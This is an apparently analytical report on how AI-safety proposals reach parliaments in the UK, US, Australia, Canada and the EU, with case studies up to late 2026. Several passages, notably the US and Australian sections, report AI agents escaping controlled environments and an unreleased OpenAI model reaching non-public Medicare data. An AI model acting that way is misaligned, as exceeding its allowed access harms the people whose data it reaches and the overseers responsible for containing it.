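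The Cold War record supports neither side completely. The hotline never became a UN system. But less than seven weeks after the hotline memorandum, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Britain that banned most nuclear tests and was open to all states. Other governments also copied the bilateral arrangements. France set up its own link with Moscow in 1966 and Britain did so in 1967, and in the 1970s both signed agreements with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war.

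For now, the American position makes replacement more likely, at least for limits on developers. Incident notification has better prospects, because a government loses little by warning more countries about an agent that is already loose. Other states can ask Washington and Beijing for similar channels without waiting for the UN to act. This would be much easier if the two governments published their definition and alert form, even if they kept the alerts themselves secret.

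## How to bring a proposal to a national parliament

A scientist or campaigner needs a government's help to reach the Security Council or the General Assembly, but can approach a national parliament directly. In the United Kingdom, anyone can send evidence to a committee of MPs, and a petition needs only five supporters to get started. Getting a law passed is much harder, because the government controls most of the timetable in the UK Parliament, as party leaders and committee chairs do in the US Congress.

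| Route | Who controls access | Time it takes | What it obliges the government to do | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | Anyone can send it; the committee decides whether to accept it | Days to write, then months until a report | UK: reply to the report. US: nothing | A committee is already studying a related subject |
| Oral evidence | UK: the committee. US: mostly the chair | Often a few weeks from invitation to hearing | The same as for written evidence | The witness knows something first-hand |
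| Private briefing | The member and the member's staff | An hour, after a wait | Nothing | The subject is technical and nobody has drafted a text yet |
| UK petition | Officials check it against published rules | Up to six months | Reply at 10,000 signatures | Many people already support the request |
| UK debate | MPs and peers who apply for one | Weeks | Send a minister to answer | Supporters want the government's position on record |
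| UK written question | Any MP or peer | One to two weeks | Answer | One fact is missing, such as a date |
| Bill or amendment | UK: mostly the government. US: chairs and party leaders | Months or years | Obey it, once it is law | The text is ready and a majority is within reach |
| Treaty approval | The government chooses when to submit the treaty | Months or years | UK: hold off while the Commons objects. US: win two thirds of the Senate | The government has already signed |

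### Evidence to British committees

Each British government department has a House of Commons select committee that examines its work. These committees have up to 11 members, who choose their own inquiries, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee is the obvious one for frontier AI. House of Lords committees cover broader subjects and have more time. The Lords also sets up special committees that study one current issue and report within a year. Peers suggest the subjects, so a proposer who finds no suitable inquiry can ask a peer to suggest the proposal's subject.

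A committee starts an inquiry by publishing its questions and a deadline. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) asks for short, original submissions that set out what the government should do and why. An existing report does not count as a submission, but the author can attach it to one. Authors may not publish their evidence before the committee does. An employee of an AI company can ask the committee to withhold their name or keep the whole submission confidential, but the committee decides.

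Only a small proportion of people who submit written evidence also give oral evidence, according to the University of Lincoln's *Engaging with Parliament* (2021). Committees often choose witnesses from the written submissions, sometimes to fill a gap in the evidence. An engineer who has tested a model for dangerous abilities therefore has a better chance of being called than someone who repeats other submissions' argument that AI needs regulation. The responsible minister often appears at the last session, and the Commons guidance encourages people submitting evidence to suggest questions for the government. A good question can be more useful than another page of argument, because the minister has to answer it in public.

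Committees try to agree their reports across party lines, which makes a recommendation harder to dismiss as partisan but can weaken its wording. A committee cannot require anyone to act on its report. The government should reply within two months, but the reply may lack substance. One committee complained, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that the Ministry of Justice had treated a letter and a consultation document as a sufficient response.

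Committees can also summon a witness who refuses to come, but they have little power to enforce the summons. Dominic Cummings, who ran the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a Commons committee in 2018. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser, as the Hansard Society post *Will they come when you do call for them?* recounts. Parliament has not fined or imprisoned anyone for contempt since 1880, and there are serious doubts about whether it still could, according to Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*. A summons also has no force against someone who stays abroad, as most heads of frontier developers can, so they are more likely to come because a refusal would look bad than because they were summoned.

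### Evidence to Congress

In the United States, the chair of a congressional committee decides which hearings to hold and invites most of the witnesses. A witness normally submits written testimony a day or two ahead, speaks for five minutes and then takes questions. House committees require witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal grants and contracts, as well as payments from foreign governments, so an organisation with foreign funding should prepare for questions about it.

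People who aren't invited to testify can send a statement for the official record, usually within about two weeks of the hearing. Asking a committee member to submit it works best. Few members will read the statement, but staff can cite it when they draft a bill.

If most of the minority-party members of a House committee ask the chair before a hearing ends, they may call their own witnesses on at least one day of hearings on the same subject. Most Senate committees have a similar rule. In practice, the two parties usually agree to let the minority choose one witness per panel, which is better for a proposer because both parties attend. The separate day is a fallback if the chair refuses to hear a particular view.

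Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and two former advisers to President Trump, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months in 2024. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so the threat is weaker when the administration sympathises with the witness. A subpoena can also demand documents, such as a developer's internal test results. An outsider has no right to request a subpoena but can tell committee staff which documents exist.

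In Australia, another way to bring a proposal to parliament is through a Senate committee. Governments seldom hold a majority in the Senate, so other parties can vote to send a subject to a committee even if the government objects.

### Private briefings

A private briefing suits a proposal that members do not yet understand, because they can admit what they do not know and the briefer can find out which part of the proposal they would support. In Washington, the most useful meeting is often with committee staff, who draft bills and suggest witnesses. In London, all-party groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest invite outside speakers, but these groups have no official powers.

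The briefer should bring a one-page summary and a draft clause or question that the member can use. Paid lobbying of Congress and work for a foreign government can both require registration, so an organisation should check the rules before its first meeting. A briefing is weak evidence of progress, because it leaves no public record and a member who listens politely has not committed to anything.

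### Questions, debates and petitions

A written question is the easiest way to get a fact from the British government. In March 2026 an MP asked when the government would ratify a convention protecting lawyers, and a minister answered eight days later (Parallel Parliament's *Council of Europe Convention for the Protection of the Profession of Lawyer* (2026)). An answer can also contain a commitment. In February, a minister who was asked about a convention on compensation for Ukraine said he expected to put it before Parliament in the current session (Parallel Parliament's *International Claims Commission* (2026)). But ministers can answer without giving the fact, and a Commons committee has raised concerns about late and poor-quality answers (UK Parliament's *Government responds to Procedure Committee report on Written Parliamentary Questions*).

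A narrow question works better than a broad one. The government can answer "Will the government require outside tests of frontier models?" with a paragraph about its commitment to safety. If a member instead asks "How many unreleased models did the AI Security Institute test last year?", the government has to either give a number or refuse, and a refusal is also informative.

Congress has no equivalent. Its members write letters, which officials may ignore. They also send written questions after a hearing, and officials usually answer these, though sometimes months later.

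Backbench MPs, who hold no ministerial or party office, can apply for a debate in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. A minister has to reply, but MPs do not vote on whether the government should act. Lords debates have a similar effect, and more former scientists, judges and officials take part in them. Either kind of debate suits a proposal whose supporters need a published government position more than a decision.

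In the UK, a petition gets a government response at 10,000 signatures, and the Petitions Committee considers it for debate at 100,000 (UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work*). Petitions that reach 100,000 are almost always debated, unless Parliament has debated the subject recently or is about to. The committee's chair wrote in PoliticsHome that the debates take place in Westminster Hall. In April 2026, the petitions site listed 282 petitions with a government response and 20 waiting for one (UK Government and Parliament's *Petitions*).

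A petition on AI must ask for a specific action that is the responsibility of the government or the Commons, and it cannot call for action against a particular company. Officials would reject "Stop OpenAI from training its next model" but could accept "Require independent safety tests before the release of frontier models". Only British citizens and UK residents can sign, and signatures collected on other websites do not count. Campaigners should also check the open petitions, because officials will reject a new petition that is similar to an open one.

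Besides scheduling a debate, the Petitions Committee can take evidence, press the government for action or ask another committee to look into the subject. Referral to a committee that questions witnesses may be more valuable than a debate, and a petitioner can suggest it well before the petition reaches 100,000 signatures.

An electronic petition in Canada needs an MP's support and 500 signatures, and the government must reply within 45 days of the MP presenting it. Getting a reply is far easier than in Britain, but no number of signatures leads to a debate. A single resident of the European Union can petition the European Parliament, whose petitions committee may call a hearing.

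### Bills and amendments

Government bills get most of the time in the House of Commons. MPs who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, and a ballot at the start of each session gives 20 of these MPs priority. The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays for these bills. An opponent can speak until the day's business ends, and at least 100 MPs must vote to end the debate sooner. Many MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies, so a bill without government support needs unusually loyal supporters. If the bill requires significant public spending, a minister must also propose a motion to authorise the spending. The bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of the session.

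A bill that fails this way can still be useful if it gives the government a tested draft to borrow. A proposer with limited time would usually do better to find a government bill on a related subject, such as cybersecurity, and ask a member to propose an amendment. The amendment must fit the scope of the bill. In the Commons the Speaker selects which amendments to debate at the later stages, but peers can normally debate every amendment proposed in the Lords. Ministers often offer a concession, such as a review with a deadline, to avoid losing a vote in the Lords.

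In the US Congress, any member can introduce a bill, but thousands of bills never get past that stage. Each bill goes to one or more committees, whose chairs decide whether to schedule a markup, a session in which members amend the bill and vote on it. In the House, 218 members can sign a petition to force a bill out of committee, but this seldom succeeds. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. Both chambers must pass the same text, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each.

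The current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills the same week, but each one gets a new number and starts again in committee. Hearing records remain available, so a sponsor can cite earlier testimony when asking a new chair for a markup. A new AI bill introduced in December 2026 has almost no chance of passing on its own. A proposer would do better to revise the draft and find a sponsor who will sit on the relevant committee in January.

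An amendment to a bill that Congress has to pass may avoid this problem. Congress has passed a defence policy act every year for more than six decades, and members attach provisions on many other subjects to it. A reporting duty for developers who sell AI to the armed forces would fit easily, while a general licensing system for frontier models would meet more resistance.

Canadian private members' bills can continue into the next session and lapse only when Parliament dissolves for an election. Members of the European Parliament cannot introduce laws, but they can ask the European Commission to propose one and then amend its draft. A proposer in Brussels therefore needs to approach the Commission as well.

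### How parliaments affect diplomacy

Most proposals for international agreement on AI depend on what a government's negotiators are willing to request, and a parliament can put pressure on those negotiators. In June 2026, a bishop in the House of Lords asked whether the government was pressing for common standards on labelling AI-generated content before the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance*, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that Britain would share its best practice. After the meeting, a member could ask which wording Britain had proposed and who had opposed it, and officials who expect that question have a reason to propose something.

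The United States Congress can also set policy through conditions in spending laws. In 1992 it used one to impose a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests and to bar American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked the restriction but signed the law, President Clinton extended the moratorium, and in 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Since 2011 another spending condition has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. Congress could fund a permanent office for the US-China incident channel or forbid officials to spend anything on it. British MPs have much less of this power, because only the government can propose spending.

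Treaties are hardest to approve in the US Senate, where two thirds of the senators present must vote for them. The 1996 test-ban treaty won only 48 votes in 1999, with 51 against. The Senate thus refused to make permanent a policy that Congress had helped bring about. Presidents can avoid a Senate vote by making executive agreements or political commitments, so senators have no vote on the AI understanding that Trump reached with China in September 2026. But federal law requires the State Department to report international agreements to Congress, including, since 2023, some important non-binding ones. A senator can ask for the text of the understanding and check whether it contains more than the published version.

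In the United Kingdom, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. A vote against it in the House of Commons stops ratification for another 21 sitting days, and MPs can repeat the vote indefinitely. The House of Lords alone cannot block a treaty. In January 2024 peers voted that the government should not yet ratify an asylum treaty with Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later. Neither House can amend a treaty, and neither is guaranteed a debate.

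Outsiders have a better opportunity in Australia, where a joint committee of parliament reviews proposed treaties before the government ratifies them and invites public submissions. A proposer therefore does not have to persuade anyone to start an inquiry.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports that legal scholars describe it as the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention is also an example of how parliaments and governments can delay a treaty that hardly any of them oppose in public.

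The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted can enter into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three of the organisation's member states. Three months must then pass, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified it in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

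Ratification by the European Union would count towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from member states of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member state. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all G7 members among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only through the EU. The three member states will therefore probably come from the 15 that have signed, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. A campaigner might make faster progress in a small parliament such as Iceland's or Montenegro's, and either country's ratification would count as much as the United Kingdom's.

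The EU took 20 months after signing the Council of Europe's AI convention to approve it. The European Parliament had to consent, and did so in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU deposited its ratification two months later at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

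#### What ratification would add to AI safety

The convention would do less for AI safety than its status suggests. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the risk of losing control of AI arises during that research. The convention might cover a test in which an AI agent escaped and reached hospital records, but a government could dispute this.

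Parties must have measures to manage AI risks, including tests before first use "where appropriate". They must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. A government could meet that second duty and still decide against a ban, but a member of parliament could then demand to see the assessment.

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires each government to declare whether it will apply the main principles directly to private companies or address the risks from them in other ways. The EU and Norway chose direct application, the EU mainly through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The Dutch treaty database shows no declaration by the United Kingdom, so the British government still has to make one when it ratifies. MPs could ask for a draft now, since the declaration will determine how much the treaty requires of AI companies.

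#### Why national ratifications are slow

Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, talks between ministries, a legal review and new laws, according to Portfolio. Governments also have political reasons to wait. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will interpret it and monitor how they carry it out. Portfolio cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that governments gain credit for signing a binding text before its mechanisms are operating. Signing still has some legal effect, because signatories must not defeat the convention's purpose before they ratify it.

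The British government has not set a date for ratifying the convention. It was asked in the Lords in early February 2026 when it would ratify the convention and how it would implement it, according to Hansard. Lord Clement-Jones asked again in June, and Lloyd replied only that the convention was flexible and suited Britain's sector-by-sector regulation. Britain signed another Council of Europe treaty, on match-fixing in sport, in December 2018 but did not lay it before Parliament until June 2026, according to the UK Government's *Statement to Parliament regarding the Council of Europe Convention* (2026). At that pace, the AI convention would reach Parliament in 2032.

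An MP could next ask which British laws would have to change before ratification, which should be harder for ministers to avoid answering. If no laws would have to change, the government has little reason to wait. If ministers name some, supporters know which bills to press for. The same tactic is unlikely to work in the United States while Trump opposes international regulation of AI, because the Senate cannot approve a treaty the president has not submitted.

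### Working between parliaments

Supporters can also organise across borders. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a Geneva-based organisation of more than 180 national parliaments, adopted a resolution on AI, democracy and human rights in October 2024. The resolution is not binding, but under the IPU's statutes, members should bring its resolutions to their own parliaments and governments. An MP can therefore ask what their own parliament or government has done about this resolution.

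A proposer can reach the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) through a national delegation, which can suggest subjects and amendments for the IPU's twice-yearly assemblies. This route is slow and leads only to another request for parliaments to act, so it makes most sense for a proposal that needs similar laws in many countries, such as one on incident reporting. It is much less useful for limiting frontier AI training in the United States, because Congress is not a member.

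Smaller meetings can have a more specific purpose. At a conference in the British Parliament in December 2025, the chair of the Council of Europe's AI committee discussed how parliamentarians could promote ratification, according to the Council's *CAI Chair Participates in Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence in London* (2025). At such a meeting, MPs from four signatory countries could agree to put the same question to their governments in the same week. MPs could then more easily challenge a minister who says Britain is waiting for other countries.

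### How parliamentary proposals stall

**A hearing may not lead to a bill.** Early signs of this are that no member asks for draft wording afterwards and that the committee moves on to another subject. A witness can reduce the risk by giving a friendly member a draft clause before the hearing and asking the committee to take it up during the testimony. In Britain, another sign is the government's reply to the committee's report, where "We will keep this under review" usually means no.

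**A bill may stall because it is given no time.** In London, a private member's bill placed behind several others on a Friday has no realistic chance of a debate. In Washington, a committee chair may praise a bill but refuse to schedule a markup. In either case, more co-sponsors help only if some of them can influence the timetable. The sponsor should ask the chair or minister what would have to change for the bill to get time and, if there is no clear answer, look for another bill to amend.

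An open letter from 100 MPs may include no minister, committee chair or party spokesperson among its signatories. Their support is still worth having when the government's majority is small, or when the opposition has promised to act and may soon win power. Otherwise, a proposer should ask the signatories to arrange the next meeting, then spend the following month trying to persuade the minister's advisers.

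## What parliaments did with the AI safety proposals they heard

Of the five legislatures compared here, only the European Union's has passed a law imposing safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. The legislatures of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada heard similar warnings, often from the same companies and scientists, but had not passed such a law by early December 2026.

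| Case | Request | Route | Result by early December 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, licensing | A federal agency to license powerful models | Senate testimony, May 2023 | No licensing law | Three and a half years |
| United States, ban | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI | Bills in both chambers, September 2026 | Bills in committee | Under three months |
| United Kingdom | Binding rules, then a ban on superintelligence | Private briefings, debates and a private member's bill | No frontier AI bill from the government; a plan for an international agreement | About two years |
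| Australia | An account of OpenAI's breach and a duty to report such incidents | Committee hearing | An apology; the government is considering a reporting duty | Under two weeks from public disclosure to hearing |
| Canada | Duties for developers of high-impact AI | Government bill and committee hearings | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Two and a half years |
| European Union | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Changes to a bill already before the Parliament | A law with fines | Just over five years from first draft to fines |

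### United States

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain capability level and could revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that included licensing, but Congress never enacted it. In May 2025 Altman, who had been the best-known advocate of licensing, told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

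In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill has not become law.

Members of Congress do not always use expert testimony as the witness intended. At a House hearing in June 2025, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, described the race to superintelligence as "humanity against time" and asked for a strategy that would also deal with the risks. The bill that members introduced that day would keep Chinese AI models out of federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. One of its sponsors, Raja Krishnamoorthi, also announced an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence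 (AI that can match people at any task) to "be aligned with human values". There is no agreed test for such alignment, so a regulator could not enforce the requirement without much more detail.

#### The ban bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

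The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of the department would adjust each year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

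The pause has no fixed end, so Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. Its ban on modifying covered systems could also stop a developer from correcting a dangerous fault, unless the bill exempts safety repairs.

Both versions are in committee. The Los Angeles Times judged the bill unlikely to pass, because the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The Trump administration also opposes mandatory licensing before release. It prefers a voluntary process, created by executive order in June 2026, in which developers share models with the government before releasing them.

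#### After the Hugging Face attack

In Washington that September, Hawley opened a probe of OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, privately briefed lawmakers. Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking them to fast-track AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Because the members cited the escapes, the incident is a likelier cause of their letter than any briefing, though Hinton's influence on them is unknown.

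The Democrats then won both chambers in the elections on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development, according to *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* in Tom's Hardware. She repeated the call later that month and said it could not wait until 2027, VOA reported.

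The bill lapses with the current Congress in January, so any progress will almost certainly have to wait for a new version. That version would have better prospects of a hearing, because Ansari sits on two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee, which received the House bill, and her party will choose the committee's next chair. Passing it would be much harder, since it would probably need some Republican votes in the Senate and would face President Trump's veto. Once Republicans lose their majority, Hawley will need Democratic support to subpoena OpenAI in his probe.

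California, New York and Illinois have meanwhile passed their own laws on frontier AI, so having developers nearby does not by itself prevent legislation.

### United Kingdom

The Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Campaigners therefore began with a government that already agreed with much of their request and had a large majority.

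#### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, focused on private briefings. By May 2025 one of its advisers had briefed more than 70 lawmakers, some of them in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. By July 2026 over 125 parliamentarians supported the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, according to the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The two figures come from different dates, so they do not show what share of briefings succeeded.

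A more specific request attracted fewer signatures. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on building superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Some supporters of regulation may not have wanted a ban, or ControlAI may have had little time to collect signatures, since the letter was dated only three days after Sobel introduced his bill.

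Parliamentarians also raised AI safety in debates. Iqbal Mohamed led one in Westminster Hall in December 2025, though part of it concerned chatbots that give harmful advice to people with eating disorders (Hansard (2025)). In January 2026 Lord Fairfax asked the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight (Hansard (2026)).

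Three weeks later Lord Hunt asked what the government planned to do about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support. Peers disagreed about a moratorium (Hansard, 2026). Hunt argued that countries had managed to agree on nuclear and chemical weapons in difficult times. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, believed that nobody could enforce one. Lord Strasburger agreed that enforcement would be very hard but saw no alternative.

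The two sceptics still wanted new duties for companies. Neville-Jones would make them report what they do with AI, and Tarassenko asked the government to consult on legally requiring developers to open their models to safety tests. A campaigner who asked only for a moratorium could miss this support.

The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake also secured a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, gave the date as 26 October, but Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, gave it as 19 November, so the debate was probably postponed. Davies described it as the first on the subject in the main chamber. Lake planned to ask for binding rules and for Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek international cooperation.

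#### Two years without a bill

In January 2025 the government agreed with a Commons committee that Britain needed a law specifically on AI. It promised to consult on one shortly and to give the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) a legal footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By September 2025 the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported. Two months later a minister told the Lords that she could not confirm the timing of any bill (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)).

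The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill either. The delay has come despite public support for regulation. City AM cites YouGov polling in which nearly four in five Britons supported an AI regulator and 90 per cent wanted developers to get approval before training frontier models.

Relations with Washington may be part of the reason. In September the United Kingdom had not signed a Finnish-led declaration, supported by more than 20 countries, that called for compulsory testing before release. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that the former minister Darren Jones suggested Britain wanted to stay aligned with the United States partly because the British institute has special access to American models. That access depends on the companies' goodwill, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic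 expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report from that month that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

#### Sobel's bill and the human rights committee

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill is much better evidence of ControlAI's influence than a list of supporters, because text it wrote reached Parliament.

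According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill would define superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously harm national security because it can displace, circumvent or subvert the relevant human authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system.

This definition avoids measuring intelligence, which the American bill would partly require. But it may cover more than its supporters intend. An AI agent that disabled a government department's computers might meet the definition without exceeding human ability in most fields. Someone would still have to judge in advance what a system could do.

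The government said the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, and by early December there was no public sign that it had advanced. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had predicted little progress because the government did not back the bill.

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a broader and more moderate law. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee asked for a single regulator and heavier duties on riskier systems. It found that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop the release of those that pose unacceptable risks.

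According to UK Parliament, the committee had questioned Google, Microsoft, Meta and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, by the end of February. So its report came more than six months after the last session. Sobel chairs the committee, so his bill and its report are not fully independent signs of concern. But the committee's members come from several parties, and they agreed on a proposal that ministers would find easier to accept than a ban.

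A government spokesperson replied that the United Kingdom has the world's best-resourced AI security institute to develop standards and safeguards, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. The reply did not answer the committee's point, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model.

#### Burnham's change of emphasis

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees, that AI was at a "tipping point". He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this remained highly uncertain (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*).

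He asked for international agreement on four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain will also seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit it hosts in November 2027.

None of this places a duty on developers. The only bill in the announcement is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and some technology suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The main burden of reporting would fall on the organisations that are attacked, which may not notice an intruder. A developer that can see its own agents' records may know about a breach long before the victim does.

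The government's Budget did provide another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not say how much would go to testing.

Burnham changed his emphasis after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said had involved AI tools. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it had taken the attack and the institute's letter to make him seriously concerned about AI. That is plausible, but he had already made AI a theme of his first UN speech in September. That month, ControlAI's supporters had also asked him to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They got a weaker version of that part of their request, without a ban, but other advisers could easily have suggested it too.

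### Australia

Australia's case began on 18 June 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public later that month.

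On 6 October a joint parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. Altman declined to attend. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. The committee also heard from artists about copyright that week, so it seems to have taken up the breach as part of a general inquiry into AI.

He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is probably the hearing's most useful admission for anyone drafting an incident law, because it shows why developers must have the duty to report.

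OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if a model misuses the internet. It alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. It has also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

The alert to New South Wales came the week before the hearing, so the hearing cannot have caused it. Albanese's disclosure and the attack on Hugging Face better explain it, although the prospect of public questioning may have helped. At the hearing, the company put its promises on record and agreed to support a mandatory reporting law. The government is considering such a law, but none had passed by early December.

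### Canada

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have imposed duties on developers of "high-impact" systems but left much of the detail, including which systems counted, to later regulations.

The House of Commons industry committee heard from many witnesses, including Yoshua Bengio in February 2024. By then the minister responsible had proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT. The amendments answered some of the criticism that the bill was vague, but also gave members more to argue about. The committee was still working through the bill clause by clause when Parliament's session ended in January 2025 and the bill lapsed.

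Canada's minority government could not force its AI rules through quickly, and it had tied them to a long privacy bill that was also disputed. After the 2025 election, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation. The bill was not revived, although the committee had collected plenty of evidence.

### European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for fields such as hiring and policing. The developer of a general-purpose model would have had few duties unless someone used the model in one of the ways the draft listed.

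The Future of Life Institute asked legislators that year to cover general-purpose systems. Member governments began to add provisions on them. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further, voting 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a position that put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products.

The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the member governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French start-up, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, had an obvious interest in the outcome. In December the negotiators agreed on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, almost exactly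 the threshold in the American ban bill.

In the EU, however, a developer whose model crosses that threshold may continue developing it without a licence. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary official code of practice from July 2025 lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. Developers may follow the code to show that they comply.

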